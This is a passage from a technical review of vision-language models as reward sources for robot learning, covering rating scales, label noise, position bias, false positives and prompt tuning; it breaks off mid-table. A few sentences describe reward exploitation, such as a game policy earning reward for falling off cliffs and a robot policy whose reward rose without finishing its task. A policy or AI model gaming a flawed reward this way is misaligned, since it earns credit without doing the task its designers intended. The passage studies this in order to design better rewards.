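Sampling can only repeat ratings that the VLM has already given, so if every image so far has been rated Bad, every batch is all Bad. On the drawer task, an Average rating for a slightly open drawer probably arrives well before the first Good one, so batches can include some Average ratings before the first success. In ALFRED, Luu and colleagues put three human demonstrations of each task into the replay buffer at the start, for both ERL-VLM and the methods it was compared with. They used about 1,000 of their 1,500 queries before the policy began to train, so the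 reward model had examples of success from the outset. The ratings still remained imbalanced, with an almost constant share of Good ones, because success comes only at the end of an attempt.

#### A loss for unreliable labels

Gemini sometimes gave different ratings to the same image, even with its randomness setting at zero. To limit the damage, ERL-VLM replaces cross-entropy with the absolute error between the label and the predicted probabilities:

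loss = sum over ratings i of |label(i) − P(i)|

Here label(i) is 1 for the rating the VLM gave and 0 for the others. If the reward model gave that rating a probability of p, the sum is 2(1 − p).

Cross-entropy gives surprising labels more weight. Its gradient with respect to p has size 1/p, so a label to which the reward model gave 20% gets twice the gradient of one to which it gave 40%. The absolute error's gradient has size 2 in both cases. Wrong labels tend to be surprising, so the absolute error removes the extra influence that cross-entropy gives them. It does the same to surprising labels that are correct, such as the first few Good ratings, which may be one reason the method also needs balanced batches.

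Luu and colleagues also tried to correct for wrong labels, much as Christiano and colleagues had done for human mistakes. On the drawer task, they spread 10% of each label evenly over the three ratings, but found that this didn't help. They think the true share of wrong labels is too hard to estimate.

They also removed the changes one at a time on the three Meta-World tasks. Switching to the absolute error helped most, and balancing helped mainly on the drawer and sweeping tasks. They ran each version only three times, so small differences mean little. The full method did about as well as RL-VLM-F on the drawer task and better on most other tasks.

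### How many ratings?

Luu and colleagues tested scales of two, three and four ratings on two tasks. Two ratings worked best for sweeping the cube into the hole, three worked best for the drawer task, and four did worse on both. Their explanation is that the cube is either in the hole or not, while a drawer can be partly open, and that a fourth rating makes the VLM's answers more ambiguous and less consistent.

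To check Gemini's ratings directly, Luu and colleagues had it rate the same successful drawer opening ten times on each scale. With three ratings, the labels generally rose as the drawer opened. With two, Gemini sometimes rated a fully successful image Bad, and with four it sometimes chose Bad or Very Bad. The errors with only two options are odd, and Luu and colleagues speculate that the VLM has some built-in bias.

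They recommend a check like this before choosing a scale for a new task, since you can't tell from the goal sentence which scale will work. Their check used a recording of an expert attempt, which may not exist for a new task, but a few photographs of finished and unfinished states might be enough.

### Training a VLM to score progress

ERL-VLM uses a general-purpose VLM and corrects for its weaknesses afterwards. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, instead trained VLMs to score robots. Their models watch a video of an attempt, read the instruction, and output a progress score for the final state:

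| Score | Final state |
|---|---|
| 1 | No change relevant to the goal |
| 2 | A small but insufficient change |
| 3 | Good progress, but major or multiple requirements unmet |
| 4 | One minor requirement missing |
| 5 | All requirements met |

They chose this scale after an experiment on three simulated tasks. Using labels computed by the simulator, they fine-tuned one VLM to predict success or failure, another to predict progress as a continuous number, and a third to predict progress in five steps. Each model then supplied the reward for a policy that already had some skill from demonstrations. Both progress models trained policies nearly as well as the simulator's true success signal did, while the model that predicted success or failure did much worse. Success or failure is apparently harder for a VLM to learn to predict, since the simulator's signal also had only two values and worked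 well. One possible reason is that a mistake on a two-value scale reverses the reward, while a mistake on a five-step scale often moves it by only one step.

This seems to conflict with ERL-VLM, where two rating levels worked best for sweeping. But Luu and colleagues asked a VLM with no training on their scale to rate single images, while Lee and colleagues trained theirs on correct labels and had it score whole attempts. Five levels may be too many for the first setup but fine for the second.

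#### Too many successes

The training data was skewed toward high scores, the reverse of the usual imbalance. Its biggest source, Open X-Embodiment, contains about a million robot demonstrations. Lee and colleagues gave each one a 5 because people record demonstrations to show a task done properly. A model trained on little else could learn to give everything a 5.

Lee and colleagues turned videos of successful robot trials into examples of failure in two ways. First, they paired a video with a different instruction. A video of a robot placing a pepper in a pot is a complete failure if the instruction was to clean the pot, and a partial success if it was to put the pepper on the shelf. They also cut videos short while keeping the original instruction, so that the robot stops before it finishes. A VLM checked the resulting scores and rejected those that did not fit the scale. Lee and colleagues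 then added real failures from RoboArena, a collection of robot trials that people had scored by hand, for a total of 45,072 training examples.

The smaller of the two RoboReward models was off by 0.845 points on average on a test set whose labels people had checked. Training it without the invented failures raised the error to 1.450, and leaving out only the shortened videos raised it to 1.075. On RoboArena's videos the error stayed near 0.8 in all three cases, so training on real failures from one type of robot had not taught the model to recognise failure on others.

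The larger RoboReward model had the lowest error of the 22 VLMs in the test, at 0.665. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which had no such training, came close at 0.691, while the model that Lee and colleagues started from scored 0.892. Errors varied a lot around these averages. On videos of one two-armed robot, the larger RoboReward model was off by 1.394 points. All the outside models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may have changed the ranking.

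#### One score per attempt

RoboReward gives the policy a single reward at the end of each attempt, so training must determine which earlier actions deserve the credit. Lee and colleagues used RoboReward to improve a policy that had already learned from demonstrations and could open a real drawer 10% of the time. Learning from that single reward would be very hard for a policy that started from random weights and never opened the drawer.

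Training ran for 6,000 steps with attempts of at most 70 steps, so the whole run may have needed only about a hundred scores. At that rate, a large VLM can supply the reward during training. The slow part, a chain of several models that generates and checks labels, ran before training began.

| Source of the reward | Open a drawer | Move a toy monkey |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10% | 5% |
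| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 45% | 10% |
| RoboReward (larger model) | 80% | 50% |
| Person judging success | 90% | 75% |

The success rates in the table come from 20 trials, so 80% and 90% differ by two trials. The gap between RoboReward and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics, is much larger. It is also consistent with their errors on the test set, which were 0.665 for RoboReward and 0.906 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. In the simulated experiments, the correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the success of its policies was 0.83. Lee and colleagues did not test a pairwise reward, so their results show that training a scorer helps, but not whether scores work better than comparisons.

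### A threshold on "yes"

The simplest question about an attempt is whether it succeeded. A VLM that answers "yes" or "no" first computes a probability for each word it could write, and a program can read that probability directly. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, turned it into a reward with a cut-off α:

reward = 1 if P("yes") > α, and 0 otherwise

They set α to 0.8. A direct answer works roughly like a cut-off of 0.5, because the VLM picks whichever word is likelier.

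Guo and colleagues used simulated attempts to improve a robot policy. A video-generating model simulated what would happen when the policy acted, the VLM judged each video, and the policy trained only on those that passed. The VLM was given 16 frames per attempt and had been briefly fine-tuned on real attempts that people had labelled as successes or failures.

Direct answers produced too many false positives. Guo and colleagues labelled 40 attempts by hand, and the VLM judged eight of the 18 failures to be successes. It also missed seven of the 22 real successes. About a third of the 23 attempts that would have gone into training were therefore failures, which teach the policy to repeat mistakes. Guo and colleagues report that the higher cut-off substantially reduced these false positives.

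A stricter cut-off can only reject more of the real successes, but that does little harm here because the video model produced 500 attempts per task in each round, enough for the program to discard some good ones. A robot that practises in the real world has far fewer successes to spare, so it might need a lower cut-off.

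## How often are the model's comparisons wrong, and does image order matter?

A VLM can get a comparison wrong for several reasons, and the reason affects how much the error harms the policy. Suppose the goal is to open a drawer, and a VLM prefers an image of a shut drawer to one of a half-open drawer. It may have mistaken a shadow for a gap, a random error that it wouldn't make on most similar images. It may favour whichever image comes first in the prompt, which is position bias. Or it may favour the shut drawer because that image is brighter, a systematic preference for a feature unrelated to the goal.

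### What each error does to the reward

Random errors mostly average out, because the reward model pools the labels of similar pairs. If the VLM is right on 75% of such pairs, the majority of nine independent labels is wrong about 5% of the time, and the majority of 25 about 0.3%. The errors still shrink the gap in reward between the two drawers.

An error is random here if it varies from one pair of similar images to the next. The VLM may still make the same mistake every time it gets the same prompt, especially at temperature zero, so labeling a new pair usually helps more than relabeling an old one.

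The effect of position bias depends on how the program orders the images. If the VLM always picks the first image and the order is random, the half-open drawer wins half of its comparisons with the shut one, so the gap is 0 and the reward model learns nothing from those labels. A weaker bias only shrinks the gap. A fixed order is worse. If a program always put the newer image second, a VLM biased towards second images would favour newer ones, and the reward model would learn to reward whatever the latest attempts look like. RL-VLM-F avoids this by drawing both images at random from its buffer. A method that compares the robot's current view with an earlier one has a natural order, so its designer has to shuffle the images deliberately.

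Shuffling the image order does not remove a systematic preference for something in the images. If the VLM picks the brighter of two equally open drawers 80% of the time, it does so whether that image comes first or second. The learned reward for the brighter image settles 1.4 higher, and extra labels only make that estimate more precise. A policy could then earn reward by moving the arm so that its shadow falls elsewhere, without touching the drawer. Two VLMs with the same 80% accuracy can therefore train very different policies if one makes scattered mistakes and the other makes the same mistake every time.

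### Accuracy on robot tasks

Wang and colleagues checked their VLM's labels against each task's true reward function. They sorted the image pairs into ten groups by the difference in true progress between the two images (for the drawer, how far it is open). As the difference grew, the VLM was right more often and wrong or undecided less often. The trend was clearest for balancing the pole, opening the drawer and pushing a ball into a goal. Right labels outnumbered wrong ones on every task. The labels came from Gemini-Pro and, for cloth folding, GPT-4V, both now more than two years old.

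The labels are least accurate when the two images differ little, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Small differences are common early in training, when most images show a drawer that has barely moved, and late in training, when a good policy produces many images of a drawer that is almost fully open.

*VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracies for individual tasks from a test used to choose the VLM that would supply comparisons for its method. The test gave each VLM 100 pairs of images for each of ten tasks, including the drawer and four from Minecraft. The second image was better than the first in 50 pairs, and worse or equally good in the other 50.

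| Model | Drawer | Lowest of the ten tasks | Highest of the ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 84% | 70% | 91% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 65% | 60% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 67% | 50% | 76% |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 56% | 53% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 56% | 50% | 85% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 54% | 52% | 90% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 50% | 32% | 69% |
| Gemma-3-12b | 50% | 50% | 54% |
| CLIP | 7% | 7% | 67% |

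Gemini-2.0-Flash averaged 82% accuracy, so about 18% of its labels were wrong, close to the 20% to 30% that Luu and colleagues found in PLARE. With only 100 pairs per task, chance can move an accuracy of 80% by about eight points in either direction, so small differences between models on one task mean little.

Some of the smaller models were probably not comparing the images at all. Gemma-3-12b scored exactly 50% on seven tasks and DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny did so on five. Random guessing would match exactly 50 of 100 labels only 8% of the time, so these repeated scores suggest that the models gave the same answer to every pair. Chen and colleagues counted "unsure" and "no difference" as choosing the first image, so a model that always chose the first image, always chose the second or always abstained would score exactly 50%.

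The same rule affects the better models. It counts an abstention as right in half of the pairs and wrong in the other half, whereas RL-VLM-F discards a pair when the VLM abstains. The percentages therefore differ somewhat from the accuracy of the labels that would reach a reward model.

CLIP's 7% accuracy on the drawer task is much worse than guessing, so it must have consistently preferred the wrong image. Chen and colleagues presumably ranked the two images in each pair by their similarity to the goal sentence, "The drawer is opened," and CLIP apparently scored the less open drawer as more similar almost every time. Reversing all its answers would have given 93%. A reward model trained on the original answers would learn to reward shutting the drawer, and more labels would only reinforce this.

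Accuracy also depends on the prompt. Gemini-2.0-Flash labeled 84% of the drawer pairs correctly when asked for a label straight away, but only 64% when it first answered in free text and then reduced its answer to a label. A prompt that first asked for a description of each image, much like the one in RL-VLM-F, brought accuracy back to 84%. In the Minecraft task of fighting a spider, the three prompts gave 82%, 72% and 62%, in the same order, so describing the images first did worst there.

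The numbers in the Gemini row of the table come from different prompts for different tasks. The 70% for moving a glass of water and the 87% for pushing a ball into a goal come from the prompt that asks for descriptions. Chen and colleagues then trained their policies with the direct prompt, which scored 58% and 73% on those two tasks.

### Does the answer change when the images swap places?

The direct test of position bias is to show the model the same pair in both orders and measure how often the chosen image changes (the order-flip rate). Wang and colleagues did not run this test, and Chen and colleagues' table combines the results for the two positions into one number. The evidence on order comes mainly from other kinds of images and questions.

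Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating Position Bias of Multi-image Vision-Language Models*, tested four VLMs on multi-image questions whose correct answers didn't depend on image order. They ran each benchmark several times with the images shuffled, then compared the most and least accurate runs. The two runs gave different answers to nearly 30% of the questions for most of the open models, and to about 25% for GPT-4o. Accuracy changed much less, because some answers went from wrong to right while others went from right to wrong. The accuracy of OpenFlamingo, an open model, ranged from 30% to 38% on one benchmark. Comparing the best and worst runs probably overstates the effect of a typical shuffle.

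To test how an image's position affects accuracy, Tian and colleagues showed the VLMs 5 to 20 images and asked the same question about each, such as how many cats it contained. The open models did better on later images. With 20 images, OpenFlamingo was right about 37% of the time on the first and 50% on the last, compared with 34% for random guessing. GPT-4o did well on images near the start and end and worse on those in the middle. Because a pair has no middle image, this weakness matters more for rankings of larger groups, like those that Katkuri and colleagues collected.

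Tian and colleagues trace much of the effect to the way VLMs process their input. Most VLMs read images in order, as they do text, so they can use the first image when encoding the second, but not the second when encoding the first. Accuracy became much more even across positions when every image could draw on every other, or when none could.

In *Lost in Translation*, Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to preference judgments. In their benchmark, MM-JudgeBench, a VLM picks the better of two written answers to a question about one image. They ran every pair in both orders, in 25 languages, and measured position bias as the difference in accuracy between the two orders. Averaged over two sets of questions, the difference ranged from 2.2 points for Qwen3-VL-8B to 30.9 for InternVL-3.5-2B.

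Average accuracy can completely hide an image-order bias. On the general question set, the versions of Qwen3-VL with four and eight billion parameters were right 61.9% and 62.2% of the time, but accuracy differed between the two image orders by 36 points for the smaller model and 2.5 for the larger. The smaller model was therefore right roughly 80% of the time in one order and 44% in the other. Among the more accurate commercial models, GPT-5-Mini had the smallest difference and Grok-4.1-Fast had a very large one. In the InternVL-3.5 and Gemma-3 families, the bias was about twice as large in other languages as in English.

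This measure can miss order bias, though. If the better answer came first in exactly half of the original pairs, a VLM that always picked the first answer would score 50% in both orders, and the difference would be 0. A large difference is therefore strong evidence of bias, but a small one could mean either that the VLM has little bias or that the pairs are balanced. On the second set, which asks about charts, the difference was at most 6.2 points for every open model, and either explanation could account for that. An order-flip rate avoids the problem because it checks each pair separately.

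*VisionQ* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests VLMs on comparisons taken from computer vision papers, which often print the outputs of several methods side by side and state which is best on some criterion, such as preserving thin structures. The VLM sees two to four of these outputs, without the methods' names, and must pick the best on that criterion, with no option of a tie. An answer counts as correct if it matches the original paper's claim. On 309 questions, the best of 21 VLMs, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 69% of the time, against 32% for guessing.

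They then showed each question to six of the VLMs again, rotating the options until each had stood in every position.

| Model | Same choice in every order | Last option chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 36% |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 51% | 39% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 44% | 38% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 20% | about 30% |
| Random guessing | 14% | 30% |

Even the strongest model changed its choice at least once on about a third of the questions. Its average accuracy stayed nearly the same, as in the test by Tian and colleagues. These rates are probably higher than an order-flip rate for pairs would be, because each four-option question is tested in four orders and a single changed answer counts as a failure.

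The last column shows two different problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.3-codex and MiMo v2.5 favoured the last option. Gemma-4-E4B changed its choice far more often but did not favour the last option, so Vu and colleagues describe its problem as instability. Some of these changes may have nothing to do with order, since another Gemma model scored 48.5% in one run of the standard test and 53.7% in a second.

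A bias measured with one prompt may also not carry over to another. When Vu and colleagues used a larger set of questions and added the figure's caption and a row name to the prompt, Gemma-4-E4B picked the last option 51% of the time, although that option was correct only 39% of the time. The model was right on 66% of the questions whose answer came last and on 41% of the rest.

None of these three studies used robot frames. The accuracies for robot tasks come from models released by 2025. Vu and colleagues measured GPT-5.5's accuracy but did not include it among the six models in their order test. These results therefore don't show how often a current frontier model would change its answer if two images of a drawer were shown in the opposite order.

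### A preference for the wrong thing

Vu and colleagues also looked for systematic preferences. When they replaced the question about a particular criterion with "Which output is better overall?", the six VLMs kept between 86% and 97% of their accuracy. Accuracy should have dropped much more if the models had been judging the criterion. When the researchers replaced the outputs with blank tiles, accuracy fell to about chance, so the models were using the images. They seem to have relied largely on general appearance.

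Vu and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this evidence. The correct answer was always the original paper's own method or a variant of it, and a paper's own method may well look best both overall and on the named criterion. A better test would use outputs for which two criteria favour different winners. The criterion did have some effect, since dropping it lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by seven points and GPT-5.3-codex's by nine.

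The errors look systematic. On ten questions, all 21 VLMs disagreed with the original paper, and typically 17 of them chose the same output. Random mistakes would have been spread across the other options. Polling several VLMs would not have changed these answers. Two people answered six of the ten questions, and on four of those at least one of them agreed with the VLMs, so the paper's claim may be wrong in some cases.

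A researcher could run the same check on the drawer by labelling a few hundred pairs twice, once with the goal sentence and once with a question about which picture is better overall. If the labels barely change, the reward may depend more on how the pictures look than on the drawer. Pairs of equally open drawers under different lighting would test the brightness example directly, because a VLM that judged only the drawer would choose the brighter picture about half the time.

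### What asking twice achieves

The usual fix for position bias is to ask about each pair in both orders. Suppose a VLM picks the better image 90% of the time when that image comes first and 60% of the time when it comes second. If we ask about each pair once, in random order, the VLM's labels are right 75% of the time.

Now let the program ask both ways and keep a label only if both answers name the same image. If the mistakes in the two answers are independent, the outcomes are:

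| Outcome | Calculation | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers right | 0.9 × 0.6 | 54% |
| Both answers wrong | 0.1 × 0.4 | 4% |
| Answers disagree | 1 − 0.54 − 0.04 | 42% |

The program keeps 58% of the pairs, and 93% (0.54 / 0.58) of the labels it keeps are right. The 42% it discards is also the order-flip rate.

A high order-flip rate doesn't prove position bias. A VLM that is right 75% of the time in both positions, with independent mistakes, has no position bias but still changes its choice on 37.5% of pairs when the images are swapped. Position bias makes the flips favor one position. For example, a VLM biased toward the first position might pick whichever image comes first in both orders on 36% of pairs, and whichever comes second on 6%. The unbiased VLM does each on about 19%.

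Assuming independence is also optimistic, because a pair that is hard in one order is probably hard in the other. Suppose instead that the VLM's behaviour on each pair is fixed: on 60% of pairs it picks the better image in both orders, on 30% it picks whichever comes first, and on 10% it picks the worse image in both orders. Its accuracy is still 90% when the better image comes first and 60% when it comes second. But asking twice now discards 30% of the pairs, and only 86% of the remaining labels are right. The remaining errors don't depend on order, so asking twice would never catch errors caused by a preference for bright pictures, for example.

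Asking twice also uses up queries. With 20,000 questions, RL-VLM-F's limit for the drawer, a program could collect 20,000 labels that are right 75% of the time, or ask about 10,000 pairs in both orders and keep 5,800 labels that are right 93% of the time. In information theory, a label that is right 75% of the time carries 0.19 bits of information about which image is better, and one that is right 93% of the time carries 0.64 bits. The totals are about 3,800 and 3,700 bits, so asking twice has almost no advantage for a fixed number of questions if the image order is random and the reward model averages errors well.

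The VLM is more likely to contradict itself when comparing two images of a drawer in nearly the same position than when comparing a shut drawer with an open one, so the discarded pairs aren't a random sample. The remaining labels make the VLM look more reliable than it is and provide little information about small steps of progress.

In the example, the VLM picks the first image 65% of the time and is right in 69% of those cases. When it picks the second image, it is right 86% of the time. A program could use this known bias by giving second-image labels more weight in training, without asking the VLM any extra questions.

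### Other repairs

Some repairs change how the program combines the answers. Vu and colleagues averaged the logarithms of the VLM's probabilities for each option over all orders. This raised Gemma-4-E4B's accuracy from 47% to 57% on their larger question set, at an average of 2.8 queries per question. Counting votes over the orders lowered the same model's accuracy from 46% to 37% on the 309 questions, partly because Vu and colleagues scored a tied vote as wrong. Unlike votes, probabilities distinguish a confident answer from a near tie.

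PriDe, an existing method that estimates how much a model favours each position and corrects for it, added only 0.9 points because the estimated preference was close to zero. A fixed correction can remove a consistent preference for one position, but it can't stop a model from changing its answers unpredictably.

Training the VLM to ignore order worked better. Vu and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-4-E4B on each question once with its options in every order, so the correct option appeared in each position equally often. Accuracy on questions from unseen papers rose from 50% to 61%, with a single query per question. Fine-tuning on the same questions without the reordered copies raised accuracy by only two points. The reordered copies also gave the model more examples to learn from, which may explain part of the gain. The model trained on every order still favored the last option, picking it 44%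 of the time, down from 51%, though it was correct only 39% of the time.

Tian and colleagues' method, SoFA, changes the network without training it. It blends the usual one-way processing of images with a version in which each image can draw on all the others, and it raised accuracy by two to three points on average. SoFA requires access to the model's internals, so it only works for models whose weights are available. Chen and colleagues put the check in the reward model, which gives a reward only when its judgments in both orders agree. Their policies did notably worse without this check.

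Letting the VLM abstain removes weak labels without a second query that swaps the images. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the VLM abstained most often when the two images were close, so most of the removed labels are probably unreliable. Abstention also removes some information, because a VLM that is right 55% of the time on nearly identical drawers would still push the reward in the right direction over thousands of labels, as long as its errors were random. Abstention does nothing about a systematic preference, because the VLM doesn't abstain on those pairs.

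A program can also filter out suspicious labels, for instance by dropping any label to which the reward model gave only a 2% chance. This catches isolated mistakes once the reward model is mostly right. But if the reward model has already learned to score bright pictures higher, this filter will also drop correct labels that favor darker ones.

*Preference VLM* (2025), by Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, introduced PrefVLM, a method that sends uncertain labels to people. In the earlier example, with independent mistakes, a program could treat a label as uncertain when the two orders disagree. If people judged those pairs and were right 90% of the time, the full set of labels would be 92% accurate and still include the close pairs that the swap test discards. But 42% of 10,000 pairs is 4,200 human judgments, six times the 700 comparisons per task that Christiano and colleagues used to nearly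 match the true reward. A practical system would have to send people only a small part of the uncertain pairs.

People who review only the pairs the VLM is uncertain about will miss those on which it is consistently and confidently wrong. They should therefore also review a random sample of the pairs the VLM was confident about, where a preference for bright pictures would show up as repeated disagreements in the same direction.

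## Are absolute scores more reliable than comparisons?

A comparison goes wrong when the VLM picks the worse image, but a score can go wrong in more ways. If the task is to open a drawer, the score can change when the same query is repeated, stay the same while the drawer opens, shift when somebody rewords the prompt, or be high enough to count as success when the drawer is still shut. Most measurements of these faults come from image generation, with a few from robot tasks.

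### How scores go wrong

Luu and colleagues found that Gemini's rating of a single image could vary from one query to the next. Noise like this matters most when the VLM supplies the reward live. If two drawers deserve scores that differ by 0.05, and each score carries random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, a policy that gets one live score per image receives mostly noise. A reward model can average the noise out, but it needs about 130 scores for drawers similar to each one before it orders the two correctly 98% of the time.

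Scores also bunch together. On a three-step scale, every drawer between barely open and nearly open may get the same Average. In *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected scores that show this on generated pictures. They wrote 500 prompts and had an image generator draw a picture for each, often from a deliberately altered prompt, so that some pictures matched the original badly. People, and then eight VLMs, rated how well each picture matched its original prompt. On the 100 pictures of animals, GPT-4o averaged 0.67, while the people averaged 2.52 and gave no picture less than 1. If GPT-4o answered in whole numbers, it gave at least 33 of those pictures a 0, so its scores could not distinguish them from one another.

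The scale of the scores depends on the VLM and the prompt. For the same 100 pictures of people, GPT-4o averaged 1.14, GPT-4o mini 2.32 and the open model LLaVA-OneVision 3.57. Hwang and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini three versions of the scoring prompt. Its average was 1.36 with the standard prompt, 1.27 with a warning to ignore superficial changes, and 1.72 when it reasoned before answering. Reasoning first raised the average by 26%, more than any of the seven edits they made to the pictures.

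A constant shift in the scores does little harm if the prompt and the VLM stay the same throughout training, unless the method uses a fixed cut-off, such as the 0.8 in VLAW. A shift also matters if a company updates its VLM halfway through a run. The reward model would then learn from early images scored on one scale and late images on another, and might reward whatever distinguishes late images from early ones. In a comparison, the same prompt and VLM judge both images, so a shift that affects them equally cancels out.

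The remaining fault is false positives, which led Guo and colleagues to raise the cut-off in VLAW. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with Qwen3-VL-8B on a simulated task of picking up and placing a can. The model labelled 26.1% of clips in which the robot had not finished as successes, often when it had only just picked up the can.

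### Why a false positive does more harm than a missed success

In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied single-judgment rewards in three games where success is rare: the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft called Crafter, and a navigation task in Minigrid. The policy received a list of instructions, and a reward model gave it a reward based on the cosine similarity between its behaviour and the current instruction. The reward models were CLIP and its video counterpart X-CLIP, both fine-tuned on expert play.

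On all three games, policies trained with the similarity reward did worse than policies that received only the game's own reward. The reward models also gave high similarity scores to pairs that should have scored low, such as those with the clip played backwards or "do not" added before the instruction. In Montezuma's Revenge, a policy that had to fetch a key earned reward for falling off cliffs.

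Huang and colleagues suspected that false positives did more of the damage than false negatives, which are successes that earn no reward. Their theoretical argument treats the VLM's reward as an estimate h(s) of how much reward the policy can still collect from state s. Let V\*(s) be the amount that the best possible policy would collect. A false positive makes h too high and a false negative makes it too low. Adding h to the game's reward changes the problem that the policy solves, and the resulting loss has an upper bound of the form

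bias ≤ c × (A + B)

where c is a constant. A adds up V\*(s) − h(s) over the states that the best policy visits, so it grows when h is too low. B adds up h(s) − Ṽ\*(s) over the states that the trained policy visits, where Ṽ\* is the best achievable value once the extra reward is included. If h satisfies a condition that roughly means it never overestimates, B can't rise above zero. One overestimate is enough to break the condition.

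An underestimate matters only where a good policy would go, while an overestimate matters wherever the trained policy goes, and the overestimate draws the policy there. But the argument compares upper bounds, so it proves that false positives remove a guarantee, not that they always slow learning.

Huang and colleagues found that false positives hurt policies more than missed rewards in an experiment with artificial errors. They started with a reward that identified every subgoal correctly and damaged it in two ways. One version gave no reward in x% of the rewarding states. The other rewarded every subgoal but also gave a one-off reward of 0.1 at locations covering x% of the map. The error rates were equal, but the second version probably had more errors because a map has far more ordinary locations than subgoals. A robot that rarely succeeds faces a similar imbalance, which is part of the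 reason false positives are dangerous. With 1,000 failures and ten successes, a VLM that is wrong 10% of the time on each produces 100 false positives and one missed success.

#### BiMI

Their repair, BiMI (Binary Mutual Information), replaces the continuous similarity with a stricter signal. The program collects similarity scores for attempts that are known to be correct and sets a threshold q that a chosen share of them pass. The policy's reward for an instruction is then

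reward = max(1 − p, 0) if the similarity is at least q, and 0 otherwise

and the policy can collect it only once. Here p is the share of steps in the previous round of attempts at which the VLM judged the instruction fulfilled. If the VLM reported that the policy was climbing a ladder at 2% of steps, the reward for climbing is 0.98. If it reported this at 60% of steps, most of the reports are probably wrong, and the reward falls to 0.40.

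| Reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game reward only | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| With CLIP similarity | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| With BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| With a bonus for novelty | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| With BiMI and the novelty bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

Higher scores are better, and the CLIP and BiMI rows use the same reward model, which judges a single frame. BiMI tripled the score on Minigrid and helped a little on Montezuma's Revenge, where it worked much better alongside a bonus for visiting new states. On Crafter it lowered the score further, and no version with a VLM reward matched the game's reward alone. The threshold alone raised the Crafter score to 10.7, so the penalty for frequent rewards caused the drop, possibly because a survival game requires some actions repeatedly and frequent rewards for them are not necessarily mistakes.

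How far these results apply to a drawer depends on what counts as a false positive. Huang and colleagues count any reward for an unfinished instruction as one. By that definition, the hand-written drawer reward in Meta-World gives many false positives, because it rewards the arm for approaching the handle. A reward that ranks a half-open drawer above a shut one gives them too. Partial credit helps when it increases steadily towards the goal. Huang and colleagues concede that such rewards can help exploration and that their very sparse tasks may overstate the harm from false positives.

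### Tuning the prompt against false positives

Gumbsch and colleagues first trained a policy on rewards from Qwen3-VL-8B for a pick-and-place task from Meta-World. The reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task. Their method, Demo2Reward, leaves the VLM unchanged and rewrites the instruction in its prompt before training begins.

A person supplies three to ten demonstrations and marks the moments at which the task is complete. The program cuts each demonstration into clips that all start at the beginning and end one step later each time, so a demonstration of 100 steps gives 100 clips, most of them showing unfinished work. A second VLM then receives a demonstration, the current instruction and some of the clips that the first VLM misjudged, and proposes a new instruction. The program tests the proposal on all the clips and keeps it if it improves

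objective = true negative rate + 0.01 × true positive rate

The true negative rate is the share of unfinished clips that the VLM judges unfinished, and the true positive rate is the share of finished clips that it judges finished. With these weights, raising the true negative rate by one percentage point counts as much as raising the true positive rate by 100 points.

For placing the can, the original instruction had a true negative rate of 73.9% and a true positive rate of 100%, for an objective of 0.749. Tuning raised the true negative rate to 100% and lowered the true positive rate to 68.8%, for an objective of 1.007 out of a possible 1.01. An instruction that made the VLM always answer "no" would reach 1.00, and once the search found such an instruction, it rarely moved on from it. The program therefore runs the search ten times from different starting points, using different VLMs to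 write the proposals, and keeps the best result. Each run takes between one and a half and four hours.

Some of the resulting instructions are what a careful person might write, for example that the mug must be "fully under the coffee machine" or that slight rotation should be ignored. Others are odd, like one that described a blue stick as red, apparently because the gripper made it look red to the VLM. Changing only the text of the instruction reduced false positives from 26.1% to none, which again shows how much a single judgment depends on wording.

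The zero calls for some caution because Gumbsch and colleagues measured it on the same clips they used for tuning, which came from only three demonstrations. Every unfinished clip shows the first part of a successful attempt. A policy in training will drop the can, knock it over or push it against the bin, but the search included no clips of these failures.

The policy results are better evidence, because the VLM had to judge whatever the policies did. On four Meta-World tasks, with ten runs each, Demo2Reward raised the success rate by as much as 40%, and on pushing a coffee mug it came close to the simulator's true success signal. Training on the true signal gave success rates of only 60% to 80%. Policies trained with RoboReward solved none of the four tasks, although it had done well in experiments by Lee and colleagues. Gumbsch and colleagues rescaled its five-step score to run from 0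 to 1, so an unfinished attempt with a score of 3 would earn half the reward of a finished one, which may have been enough for the policy to get stuck there.

They also trained a real robot to put a lid on a pot. After about 100 attempts, the policy with the tuned instruction had a success rate 20% higher than the policy with the original, and did about as well as a policy trained with a hand-written success check. This result comes from one task and three runs. Policies learned well even though the tuned VLM missed almost a third of the successes on the can task's clips, which fits the claim that missed successes are the less harmful mistake.

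### Irrelevant features sway comparisons more than scores

A comparison has no threshold for success, so it can't label a shut drawer as open. But unless the VLM abstains, it picks a winner, possibly for reasons unrelated to the goal. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) measured how often such reasons affect judgments in both formats, but only for language models judging text.

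The researchers took real answers to the questions in MT-Bench, a set of test conversations for chatbots. A judge first chose between two answers, either by comparing them or by scoring each from 1 to 7. A language model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more confident, wordier or more flattering, with instructions not to change its facts, even the wrong ones. If the judge now preferred the rewritten answer, the researchers counted a flip. They ran each comparison in both orders and combined the results, so position bias should explain little of the outcome.

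| Judge | Flips with scores | Flips with comparisons |
|---|---|---|
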